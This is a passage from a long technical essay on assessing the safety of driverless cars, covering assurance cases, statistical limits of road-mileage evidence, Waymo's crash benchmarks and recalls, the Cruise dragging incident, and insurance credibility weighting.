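Nine practitioners used checklists, some based on UL 4600. Far fewer trusted methods that calculate a number for confidence in the whole case. Thirteen had a negative opinion of these methods, and only two had used one on a real system. Some practitioners felt that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number". In one of these methods, an analyst supplies four numbers for each item at the bottom of the argument tree and three for each claim that has others below it. A large case can have 500 items, and if 350 of them were at the bottom, the analyst would need 1,850 numbers, most of them matters of judgement.

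Research partly supports them. Diemert and colleagues report that Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce published examples of these calculations, had little success or got results they found implausible, and advised against using the methods to justify a critical system without further validation. The same objection applies to the confirmation measures in Assurance 2.0 if people use them to produce an overall score. The measures seem safer for judging whether a particular test could have exposed a bad detector.

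Seventeen of the 19 interviewees said that assessing confidence had helped their projects. But the researchers recruited through their own professional networks and interviewed only people who work on assurance cases. Engineers who had tried assurance cases and given up might have answered differently. Fourteen interviewees used the results of confidence assessments to communicate with managers, customers or other interested people, but only six mentioned using them to help decide whether to deploy a system. The most common reasons for writing a case, each given by 12 people, were to organise the argument and to comply with a standard, regulation or contract.

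### Confirmation bias and paper exercises

A company that writes a safety case because a contract demands one already knows which conclusion it wants. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long argued that this invites confirmation bias, the habit of noticing evidence for what one already believes. Someone who sets out to show that a car is safe will look for tests it has passed, whereas someone doing a hazard analysis looks for ways it could hurt people. She also objects that engineers often write the case after finishing the design, when changes are expensive. And the branches of a GSN tree can make claims look independent when they are not.

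Favarò and colleagues accept that their own format could have the same weakness, so they designed the columns for limitations and counter-arguments. They also describe assurance as part of development from the beginning. They gave the writing to safety experts who had not developed the methods being described, and another internal reviewer checks the result for bias.

These precautions are reasonable, but the counter-argument column mainly lists alternatives and Waymo's reasons for rejecting them. An objection that persuaded the authors would presumably lead them to change the method, and one they never thought of would not appear. The strongest reply to Leveson is to have someone outside the team try to defeat the case, with enough time to do so and the authority to delay a release.

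A well-known example of a bad safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking or overflowing fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the aircraft's safety case a few years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the Nimrod Review, concluded in 2009 that the work had been a paper exercise. Those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for decades. BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards open and many others unclassified, and neither the customer nor the independent adviser did enough to question the work.

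Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases. He thought a careful one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. He recommended calling them "risk cases", to make people think about what could go wrong, and wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written by people who know the aircraft. It is hard to know how many other safety cases resemble the Nimrod's, because companies usually keep them confidential and public inquiries happen only after something has gone wrong.

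*Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), a NASA-sponsored study by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, examined whether assurance cases are effective. They surveyed more than 50 publications, interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners, and identified seven benefits that people claim for assurance cases, with the evidence for and against each. But expert opinion and individual projects cannot show how many accidents assurance cases prevent. A direct test would compare similar systems developed with and without them, and serious accidents are so rare that the comparison could take decades. The guidelines for aircraft software have a similar problem, as Rushby conceded, but they have a long safety record. For now, support for assurance cases rests mostly on how they are supposed to work and on experiences like the discovery of the 25 problems.

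### Cases written by machines

Language models can now produce assurance paperwork in minutes. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) looked for evidence that this is a good idea. Of the 14 works they found on the subject, seven proposed using a model to write all or part of an argument, six to suggest defeaters, and four to translate parts of an argument into formal logic. Some proposed more than one use.

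Only eight of the works described a study of how well this worked. Some researchers asked the models questions such as how many kinds of element GSN has, which a model could have learned from online manuals. Others compared a model's output with something people had written. In one study, a model looked for defeaters to 58 statements in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider and fully matched more than half of the defeaters that people had listed. However, the examples in these comparisons came from papers published before the models' training ended, so the answers may have been in their training data. The examples were also small and academic, far simpler than a real case with hundreds of claims.

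Graydon and Lehman concluded that nobody had yet shown that the models were effective for this work. Models have improved greatly since then, so the results are little guide to what current ones can do. They also object that much of the value of a case comes from the thinking people do while they write it, which is also the expensive part. This objection applies however good the model is. Engineers who only check a case written by a model are doing a different task, and nobody knows how well they do it. Graydon and Lehman suggest also comparing the models with cheaper help, such as a checklist of common defeaters.

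They also ask how looking for defeaters relates to ordinary hazard analysis, since many published defeaters are simply things that can fail, such as the power supply. A thorough hazard analysis should have found the van, for example, before anybody wrote the case. A company that relied on a model's list of objections instead might do less of the analysis that safety depends on.

Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, replies that people are not very good at producing good assurance cases either. He accepts that the struggle to write a case can be what makes it good, but he expects automation to come to engineering anyway. He thinks engineers should have to justify using AI for now, and that in future they may have to justify not using it. Asking a model for defeaters seems less risky than asking it to write the argument, because a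 reviewer can dismiss a silly objection in a few minutes, while a fluent but faulty argument might get a car approved. Even so, a long list of machine-made objections could lead people to stop looking for more too soon.

### The hazard that nobody listed

The pedestrian case had no visible gap until the reviewer thought of the van. Each subclaim had evidence, and the step to the top claim seemed sound. A missing hazard is harder to notice than missing evidence because it doesn't leave a claim visibly unsupported.

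SACE's separate argument about the list of hazards helps, but the evidence for it can only describe how the company searched, including who took part, which methods they used and which accidents they studied. Waymo's reviewers also look at how often they discover new situations that could cause serious injury. If that rate keeps falling, that is some reason to think few are left, but it could also mean that the same people keep looking in the same places.

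A sound case therefore gives an official reason to be confident that the car is acceptably safe if the assumptions hold and the list of hazards is good enough. No case can prove that the list is complete, but the official can see these conditions, ask what supports each one, and withdraw approval when one turns out to be false.

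## How much can miles on the road establish?

A car on a public road meets hazards that nobody thought to list, so driving is a good way to find gaps in a safety case. It also produces a crash rate that officials can compare with the rate for human drivers. But serious crashes are rare, so a fleet has to drive a very long way before its rate is a reliable estimate.

### The rule of three

Suppose a car has the same small chance F of a fatal crash in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. Its chance of driving n miles without one is

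(1 − F)ⁿ ≈ e^(−Fn)

If the car drives n miles without a fatal crash, an assessor can calculate how high the fatal crash rate F could be before that result had less than a 5% chance of occurring. The limit is where e^(−Fn) = 0.05, which gives Fn ≈ 3, so the assessor can say with 95% confidence that F is no more than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is also why 3,000 clean approaches to a crossing could rule out only a miss rate above one in 1,000.

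Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that "95% confidence" means a car worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record. People easily misread it as a 95% probability that the car meets the limit, but that probability also depends on what the assessor knew before the test.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Comparisons with human drivers on more common events need much less driving. Driverless cars would need 3.9 million miles without a reported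 injury to show that their injury rate was no higher, and 1.6 million miles without a reported crash to show the same for crashes.

Showing that the cars are better than people takes far longer. If they were 20% safer, it would take about 5 billion miles to have an even chance of showing an improvement with 95% confidence, and 11 billion to have an 80% chance. In 11 billion miles, human drivers would have about 124 deaths and the cars about 99. Counts of that size vary by about 10 through luck, so a gap of 25 is only just large enough to distinguish from chance. For cars that were 5% safer, Kalra and Paddock estimate 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years of driving for the same hundred cars.

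They concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing the cars. At the time, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009. Waymo, which grew out of that project, now drives millions of miles a week, so the estimates in years are out of date, though the distances are not. But Waymo built up most of its mileage by running a public service, so that evidence came after officials had allowed the service. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had warned that it might be impossible to gauge the cars' safety accurately until a great many were on the road.

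### One failure in a billion hours

The rule of three limits the failure rate, but an official may care more about how long a clean record is likely to last. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked this out for an observer who knows nothing about a system except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another t hours is

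t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so a fleet that had driven 270 million miles without a fatal crash would have only an even chance of driving another 270 million without one. At five million miles a week, driving that distance would take about a year.

For the most critical aircraft systems, the usual target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. An observer with no other information would need a billion hours of failure-free testing to have even odds that the next billion would also be failure-free. That is about 115,000 years, and Bloomfield and Rushby note that even 1,000 copies running together would need more than a century. Such a strict target seems justified, since Littlewood and Strigini calculated that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

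The difficulty remains even when engineers repair faults as they appear. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system that was repeatedly tested and repaired. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Tests find the frequent faults first and leave the rare ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

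In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini still considered the basic message of this argument valid. Cheaper computers had made it possible to simulate far more testing, but this raises doubts about whether the simulator and the program that marks its results are correct. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit on what anyone could claim, because they thought the limit depends on the system and on what else people know about it.

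### Starting with some confidence

Bayesian inference can combine this other knowledge with a clean record. Before the test, the assessor gives a claim a probability, called the prior, and then adjusts it based on the results. But a complete prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few assessors have reasons for that much detail. When the test produces no failures, the answer depends heavily on the parts they made up. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only what they can defend and make the least favourable assumption about everything else.

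Suppose good conventional engineering makes an assessor 95% confident that a system has no dangerous faults, and the system then runs for n hours without failing. Bloomfield and Rushby say that it will probably run for another 10n. The worst case is a fault that causes failures too rarely to show up in the first n hours but often enough to show up in the next 10n. Even allowing for such a fault, the probability of another 10n hours without failure is about 96%. It falls to 93% if the assessor began with 90% confidence, and to 60% with 50% confidence. An assessor who began with no confidence would get no guarantee from this method.

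A tenfold gain is still far too small to get from a feasible test to a billion hours, but a new system doesn't need assurance for a billion hours at once. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the few copies in service might run for 100,000 hours in the first year, and with the tenfold gain, 10,000 hours of testing are enough to cover that. If the first year passes without a failure, its 100,000 hours support the next million, and the operator can add more copies. Engineers call this bootstrapping. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies the same reasoning to airliners. A new type might make about 1,000 test flights, while the whole fleet will eventually make 100 million or more, but the initial approval needs to cover only perhaps six months with a small number of aircraft.

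Developers of driverless cars already expand deployment in stages. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), Bishop and colleagues argue that this is inevitable because any claim of safety made before deployment has a real chance of being wrong. They propose using conservative Bayesian inference to decide how much driving the evidence so far can support. The first passengers and the people on the streets around them still bear the risk that the initial confidence was misplaced.

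### Where the confidence comes from

The tenfold gain came from 95% confidence that the system had no dangerous faults. But driverless-car software "cannot be expected to be fault-free", according to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that systems with learned components may therefore not qualify for the method.

Zhao and colleagues have a version that does not require perfection. Suppose a developer aims to make its cars 100 times safer than human drivers, and an assessor is 90% confident before any road testing that it has succeeded. The least favourable assumption about the other 10% is that the cars are very slightly worse than human drivers, because that is the hardest kind of failure to detect. Cars that met the target would have a 99% chance of driving 69 million miles without a fatal crash, while the slightly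 worse ones would have a 47% chance. After such a record, the assessor's confidence that the cars are at least as safe as people is

(0.9 × 0.99) / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.47) ≈ 0.95

This is a quarter of the distance in the RAND report, but the assessor was already 90% confident before the test driving began, and the driving added only five percentage points. Someone who began with 10% confidence would need 476 million miles to reach the same 95%, more than RAND's 275 million.

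The method also requires many more miles if somebody dies. By the same formula, an assessor who began with 90% confidence and then saw one fatal crash would need about 1.6 billion miles in total to reach 95%. The total is so high because the least favourable assumption after a crash is that cars meeting the target would be almost perfect, with one fatal crash in a million billion miles. A single death would then be strong evidence that the tested cars had missed the target. An assessor who could justify a less extreme assumption would need fewer miles.

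Much therefore depends on whether anyone can justify 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simulations, from verified safety subsystems that don't use machine learning, and from the history of similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini give a way to estimate how much confidence a track record justifies. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and people knew nothing about it beforehand, the expected chance that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). One success gives a two-in-three chance, and eight give 90%. A developer of driverless cars would therefore need eight earlier systems that had all proved 100 times safer than human drivers, with records long enough to show it.

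That leaves mainly simulation and guards, and a robotaxi's guard usually depends on learned perception too. It therefore seems more honest to begin with modest confidence and accept that most of the evidence must come from miles on the road.

### What Waymo's cars have done

Waymo has by far the most relevant record, reporting 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares how many crashes it had with how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

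| Crashes involving | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction | Range allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |

The counts follow from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes. The ranges are 95% intervals for counts of this size and treat the human rate as exactly known. Waymo's own intervals, calculated by similar methods, also allow for uncertainty in the human rate, but this widens them very little because people drive billions of miles in these cities. Luck could not plausibly explain reductions this large, but a bias in the comparison might, so the benchmark needs a closer look.

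Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police reports and official mileage estimates, using only passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where it operates. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. This matters because human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on the San Francisco streets Waymo uses, but 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because the mileage figures are annual averages. None of its cities gets much snow, so the comparison includes little driving in snow.

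It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi company counts only its own cars, so the fair comparison is with the per-vehicle rate. Nationally, police reports show 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so comparing Waymo with the lower figure would make its cars look much worse than they are.

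The correction for unreported crashes is more debatable. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, whereas robotaxi companies must report every one. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate to allow for the missing crashes, though it acknowledges that the national estimate may not fit its cities. Without the correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower, compared with 82% lower with the correction. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

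The serious-injury figure is more fragile because it includes only three Waymo crashes, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. Waymo relies on police reports to decide which injuries were serious, and it marks a case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Two more serious-injury crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury rate, because they have nobody inside to hurt. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger. In a sample of 167 driverless-car crashes, Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found injuries in 44% of those where the driverless car was occupied and 14% of those where it was empty. If Waymo's crashes follow that pattern, filling every car would raise its injury rate by a little over half and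 reduce the 82% to about 72%. The airbag figures also suggest that empty seats explain only a small part of the difference, since Waymo states that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It is the right one for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary driving, but it can't show that robotaxis drive better than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo would like to make that comparison too, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers travel.

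The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo had driven too little for useful statistics, so it could not have settled whether California was right to bar the cars from them. It also combines many versions of the software. Waymo correctly explains that dividing the miles by version would weaken the statistics. If ten versions had shared the miles equally, each would have about 27 million, and a version with no fatal crashes in that distance could still have an underlying fatality rate ten times the national one. It is a separate question whether miles driven by an old version count as evidence about a new one.

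### Deaths

At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over Waymo's distance. If Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes, the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound on their death rate at 1.1 per 100 million miles. That would be barely enough to suggest that the cars were no worse than human drivers.

Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes because it considers the mileage too low for a significant result. It groups them with serious-injury crashes. That category contains only three crashes, so at most three were fatal, unless others are among the cases marked unknown. The upper limit on the fatal crash rate depends heavily on how many there were.

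| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper limit per 100 million miles | Miles needed to bring the limit down to 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.7 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.3 | 578 million |
| 3 | 2.9 | 711 million |

These limits are only a rough guide. The national figure counts deaths, and one crash can kill several people. It also includes motorcycles, country roads and freeways, and Waymo advises against comparing its city driving with a national average. Crashes are also counted regardless of blame. If a speeding driver hits a robotaxi stopped at a light and dies, the crash counts against the robotaxi, just as it would against a human driver stopped there.

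Serious injuries have fallen by at least 85%, and deaths have probably fallen too if the same kinds of crash cause both. Waymo also has evidence from simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software replaced one of the drivers. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But a software flaw that rarely has any effect, but kills people when it does, would barely show in the injury figures or in a simulation of human mistakes.

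### Checks from outside the company

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, made their own comparison. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo over roughly 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. The reduction is smaller than Waymo's 82%, but the IIHS counted every crash serious enough to report to the police, including those without injuries. The average may also hide differences between cities, since Carscoops singled out Austin in its headline, *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026). The analysis is independent, though it relies on Waymo for the mileage.

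Insurance claims provide different evidence because they don't depend on whether anybody called the police. The reinsurer Swiss Re has helped produce two studies of claims involving Waymo's cars. Waymo reports that the first covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers, and no injury claims. By the rule of three, zero injury claims over that distance is still consistent with a true rate of almost 0.8 per million miles. The later study covered 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. The reductions were 86% and 90% when the comparison was limited to human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment. This partly answers the complaint that Waymo compares new cars with old ones. Waymo worked on both studies with Swiss Re, and its employees helped write the first, so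 neither is as independent as the IIHS analysis.

Jang's study needs no mileage data because it compares the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have, rather than how often they crash. It uses federal reports of driverless-car crashes from 2021 to 2024 and a national sample of human crashes. The share of driverless-car crashes that involved only one vehicle, such as hitting a pole, was between a fifth and just over half of the share for human drivers. The share in which one car turned across another's path was also less than half the human share. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit about eight times for every time they hit another vehicle, whereas human drivers hit and are hit equally often.

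None of this can confirm the 82%, because a fleet could have an unusual mix of crashes and still crash often. It does fit Waymo's breakdown, in which injury crashes at intersections fell by 96% but front-to-rear ones by only 48%. Front-to-rear crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's total. Robotaxis might be causing some of these by braking abruptly and getting hit from behind. Jang looked for signs of this in how the cars were moving at impact and found none.

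### What other companies publish

Every company that runs an automated driving system on American public roads, including Tesla, must report its crashes to NHTSA. Jang found 2,450 relevant incidents in these reports, but writes that only a few companies publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Without the mileage, we can't tell whether a fleet with ten crashes is dangerous or just drives a lot.

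Even the crash reports are hard to compare. Waymo records "none" as the type of driver in its driverless cars, while Cruise recorded a remote operator. A researcher who selected only the reports marked "none" would get a sample that was 99.8% Waymo. Towing is also an unreliable sign of damage, because companies send a tow truck for any car that can't continue by itself. In 791 crashes only the automated car needed a tow, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle did.

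The companies also write the crash descriptions. Jang used a language model to determine from them which vehicle had hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model's answer matched in only seven, even though its instructions were to consider only the contact.

Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that an assessor who makes pessimistic assumptions about missing detail can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. They consider a safety monitor that makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong. An assessor who has only the count can't tell whether the monitor missed real dangers or braked for imaginary ones.

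Waymo publishes its miles by location, a list of its crashes with their federal report numbers, and the data behind its benchmark, so other people can redo the calculation. Nevada approved Tesla, Waymo and Aviari in the same month. To compare the three companies by their records, Nevada officials would need the same files from each, with the miles divided by software version as well as by location.

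## Does a good record carry over to new software, new roads and rare situations?

Waymo's record of 271 million miles covers many versions of its software, driving on surface streets in five areas. An official might use this record to approve next month's software, or service in a city where the cars have never driven. Either decision assumes that the new case will be similar enough to the old ones. The miles alone cannot establish that, so the official needs another reason to believe it.

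Engineers could expect a good record to carry over because they know what caused it. If they know what makes self-driving cars stop for school buses, and know that an update doesn't affect it, they can expect the cars to keep stopping. Their reason could also be statistical, for example that earlier updates rarely made the cars worse, or that the new city resembles others where the cars did well. Bloomfield and Rushby would ask for knowledge of causes, while a reliabilist could accept good enough statistics.

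### How an update changed what the cars did at school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, some of Waymo's cars began driving past such buses after first stopping for them. The fleet had driven more than 100 million miles by then.

Waymo explained the fault in a filing to the federal regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had features to keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. According to Waymo, these features did not cause the fault until a release dated 20 August 2025, which reached the fleet broadly in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users intend to do. It then sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in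 the bus's way, and moved the car on while the stop arm was still out. An engineer working on predictions could easily have missed that the change also affected how the cars treat school buses.

In the first known case, on 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it. In Atlanta, a car drove around a bus while students were getting off, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened already. Austin's school district eventually documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Robot Report noted that a student was still in the road in one of the Austin cases.

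Waymo knew of 12 citations for the fault between 25 September and 14 November. At two million miles a week, that is roughly one every 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a 50,000-mile test, California's minimum for each phase, would have had about a 4% chance of producing at least one. Waymo also found no collisions related to the fault, so crash rates could not have revealed it either.

### After the fix

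Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while investigating why more cars were passing buses. Between 5 and 17 November, the company installed new software that prioritized staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of its way. Every car had the new software by the time Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. Waymo said it believed the cars now did better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

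The repair worked rather like a guard, in that engineers did not have to know why the new method misjudged the buses as long as the car could no longer move because of a wrong prediction.

Austin's schools reported five more violations in November, after Waymo had told them about a software update. This is weak evidence that the update didn't work, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November and the cars involved may not have had it yet. The school district asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, and Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would. At 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin came upon another school bus that was picking up students.

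NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what happened next. The unoccupied car was coming from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

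The car moved because a person gave it a wrong answer, so the November fix may have worked perfectly here. That cause raises questions about what the remote agent could see, how Waymo trains its agents, and why the software needed help to recognise a bus with flashing lights. Someone who counted violations without knowing the cause would take the incident as a sign that the software still had its old fault.

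On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query into the recall. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency's document (RQ26006). NHTSA had identified "a large number of reported incidents", and "a majority" of them happened after 17 November 2025, when every car had the fix. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, about three quarters of those Waymo owns (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

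The agency will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It has not yet concluded that the fix failed. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March. That suggests an improvement, though schools close for much of the summer and not every violation leads to a citation.

Before the later incidents, Waymo had found a cause of the problem and described it fairly precisely. That was enough to design a repair, but not to predict how the cars would behave at school buses afterwards, because they could still pass a bus for at least one other reason.

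### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo was the first company in the United States to offer the public fully driverless freeway rides, as eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides* reported. Freeways were new to the cars' operational design domain, and years of city driving had prepared the cars for only some of what they would meet there. A car approaches a closed lane at a much higher speed on a freeway than in a city, and it may also meet closed ramps or police officers holding back all the traffic.

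In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The problem came back in the autumn. Waymo's later recall documents list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November (cited in Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

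Those last three were presumably the cars that entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car tried to overtake police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

California's DMV changed Waymo's permit on 11 November to keep its driverless cars off the state's freeways. The department cited "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions (quoted in Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt on Highway 101 and no car had hit anything.

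Waymo also took its cars off freeways in every other market. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* notes that the company had already halted freeway rides in California once that year. The state's restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

Two more recalls followed within days. Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* that one concerned closed freeway lanes and the other manual traffic control, such as a police officer's hand signals. Both seem to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. These run two generations of Waymo's driving system, so the newer generation apparently did not remove the weaknesses. At the end of November, the remedy for closed lanes was to keep the cars off freeways.

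This remedy works even if nobody knows why the cars entered the closed lanes. A reliabilist would recommend it, and it takes effect at once. But it gives no reason to let the cars back. California has already seen the incidents continue after corrective action, so Waymo's word that new software solves the problem should count for less than it did in June. To justify the cars' return, the company could explain why the earlier corrections failed, or drive past many real closures with a safety driver ready to take over. An official would be wise to ask for both, since the explanation would indicate which kinds of closure to test.

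### A collision the software misread

School buses and roadworks are common enough for a large fleet to meet every day. A much rarer situation arose in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, when another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then Waymo's main American competitor. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

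Cruise's lawyers hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find out why, and Cruise published the review in January 2024. The software had lost track of the woman's exact position just before the impact, and it classified the collision as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to move out of traffic. Her feet and lower legs were in view of one of the car's cameras the whole time, but the software detected the legs only briefly and never classified or tracked them. Exponent thought that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

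Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible, and Cruise had included it as a safety measure. It became dangerous because it depended on the software correctly identifying the type of collision.

Cruise recalled 950 cars and estimated that, without new software, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might occur once in every 10 to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven about 5 million miles without a driver. At those rates, the chance of at least one such crash in that distance was between 5% and 39%, so a clean record up to that October would have been weak evidence that the cars were safe.

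More driving would have been an inefficient way to find this fault. An engineer could have found it by asking what the car would do if its software did not identify what it had hit, and then staging that situation with a dummy. The engineer would need some understanding of how the collision software affects the decision to pull over, but not of how a neural network recognises a leg.

### How insurers discount a record from another city

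Insurers often have to set a price before they have enough experience of a particular risk. They use credibility theory, which blends the little they know about one case with what they know about similar cases. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, applies it to Waymo's crashes in four cities. The basic formula is

estimate = Z × (the city's own rate) + (1 − Z) × (the average rate), with Z = w / (w + K)

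where w is the distance the fleet has driven in the city. K depends on how much rates fluctuate within a city compared with how much they differ between cities. If cities differ greatly, K is small and the insurer soon relies on local experience. Jang's weights imply a K of about 56 million miles, the distance at which a city's own record counts for half of the estimate.

| City | Crashes | Million miles | Crashes per million miles | Weight on own record (Z) | Estimate |
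|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 7.0 | 0.39 | 6.1 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.9 | 0.46 | 4.4 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.2 | 0.32 | 6.1 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.2 | 0.12 | 6.1 |

The counts cover June 2025 to April 2026. They include minor crashes and crashes that other drivers caused, so they are not comparable with the injury rates Waymo publishes. Jang estimated each city's mileage from Waymo's published totals.

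In Austin, Z is 7.29 / (7.29 + 56), or about 0.115. The average rate across the four cities is 5.59 crashes per million miles, so the estimate is

0.115 × 10.15 + 0.885 × 5.59 ≈ 6.1

Austin had 74 crashes. An insurer who assumed it would be like Phoenix would have expected 21, and even the blended rate gives only 45. Chance typically moves a count of 74 by about nine, so it is unlikely to explain the gap. The blending formula gives Austin's record little weight because rates also vary between software versions and between quarters. It is meant to keep errors small across all the cities combined, so it suits an insurer with many policies better than an official responsible for one city.

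Jang tries to improve on this by using data mainly from cities that resemble the new one. A small neural network compares areas about 460 metres across, using their roads, population, land use and past crashes. It learns to place areas close together if human drivers crash at similar rates there. By this measure, Boston is much like San Francisco. Austin is even more like Phoenix, with a similarity of 0.91 out of 1, but Waymo's crash rate was more than three times as high in Austin as in Phoenix.

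To test the method, Jang left out each city in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three. Models that allowed cities to differ did far better than one that treated them all alike, but the learned similarity did not beat simpler versions. Simulations suggested that reliably detecting any advantage from it would take about twelve cities.

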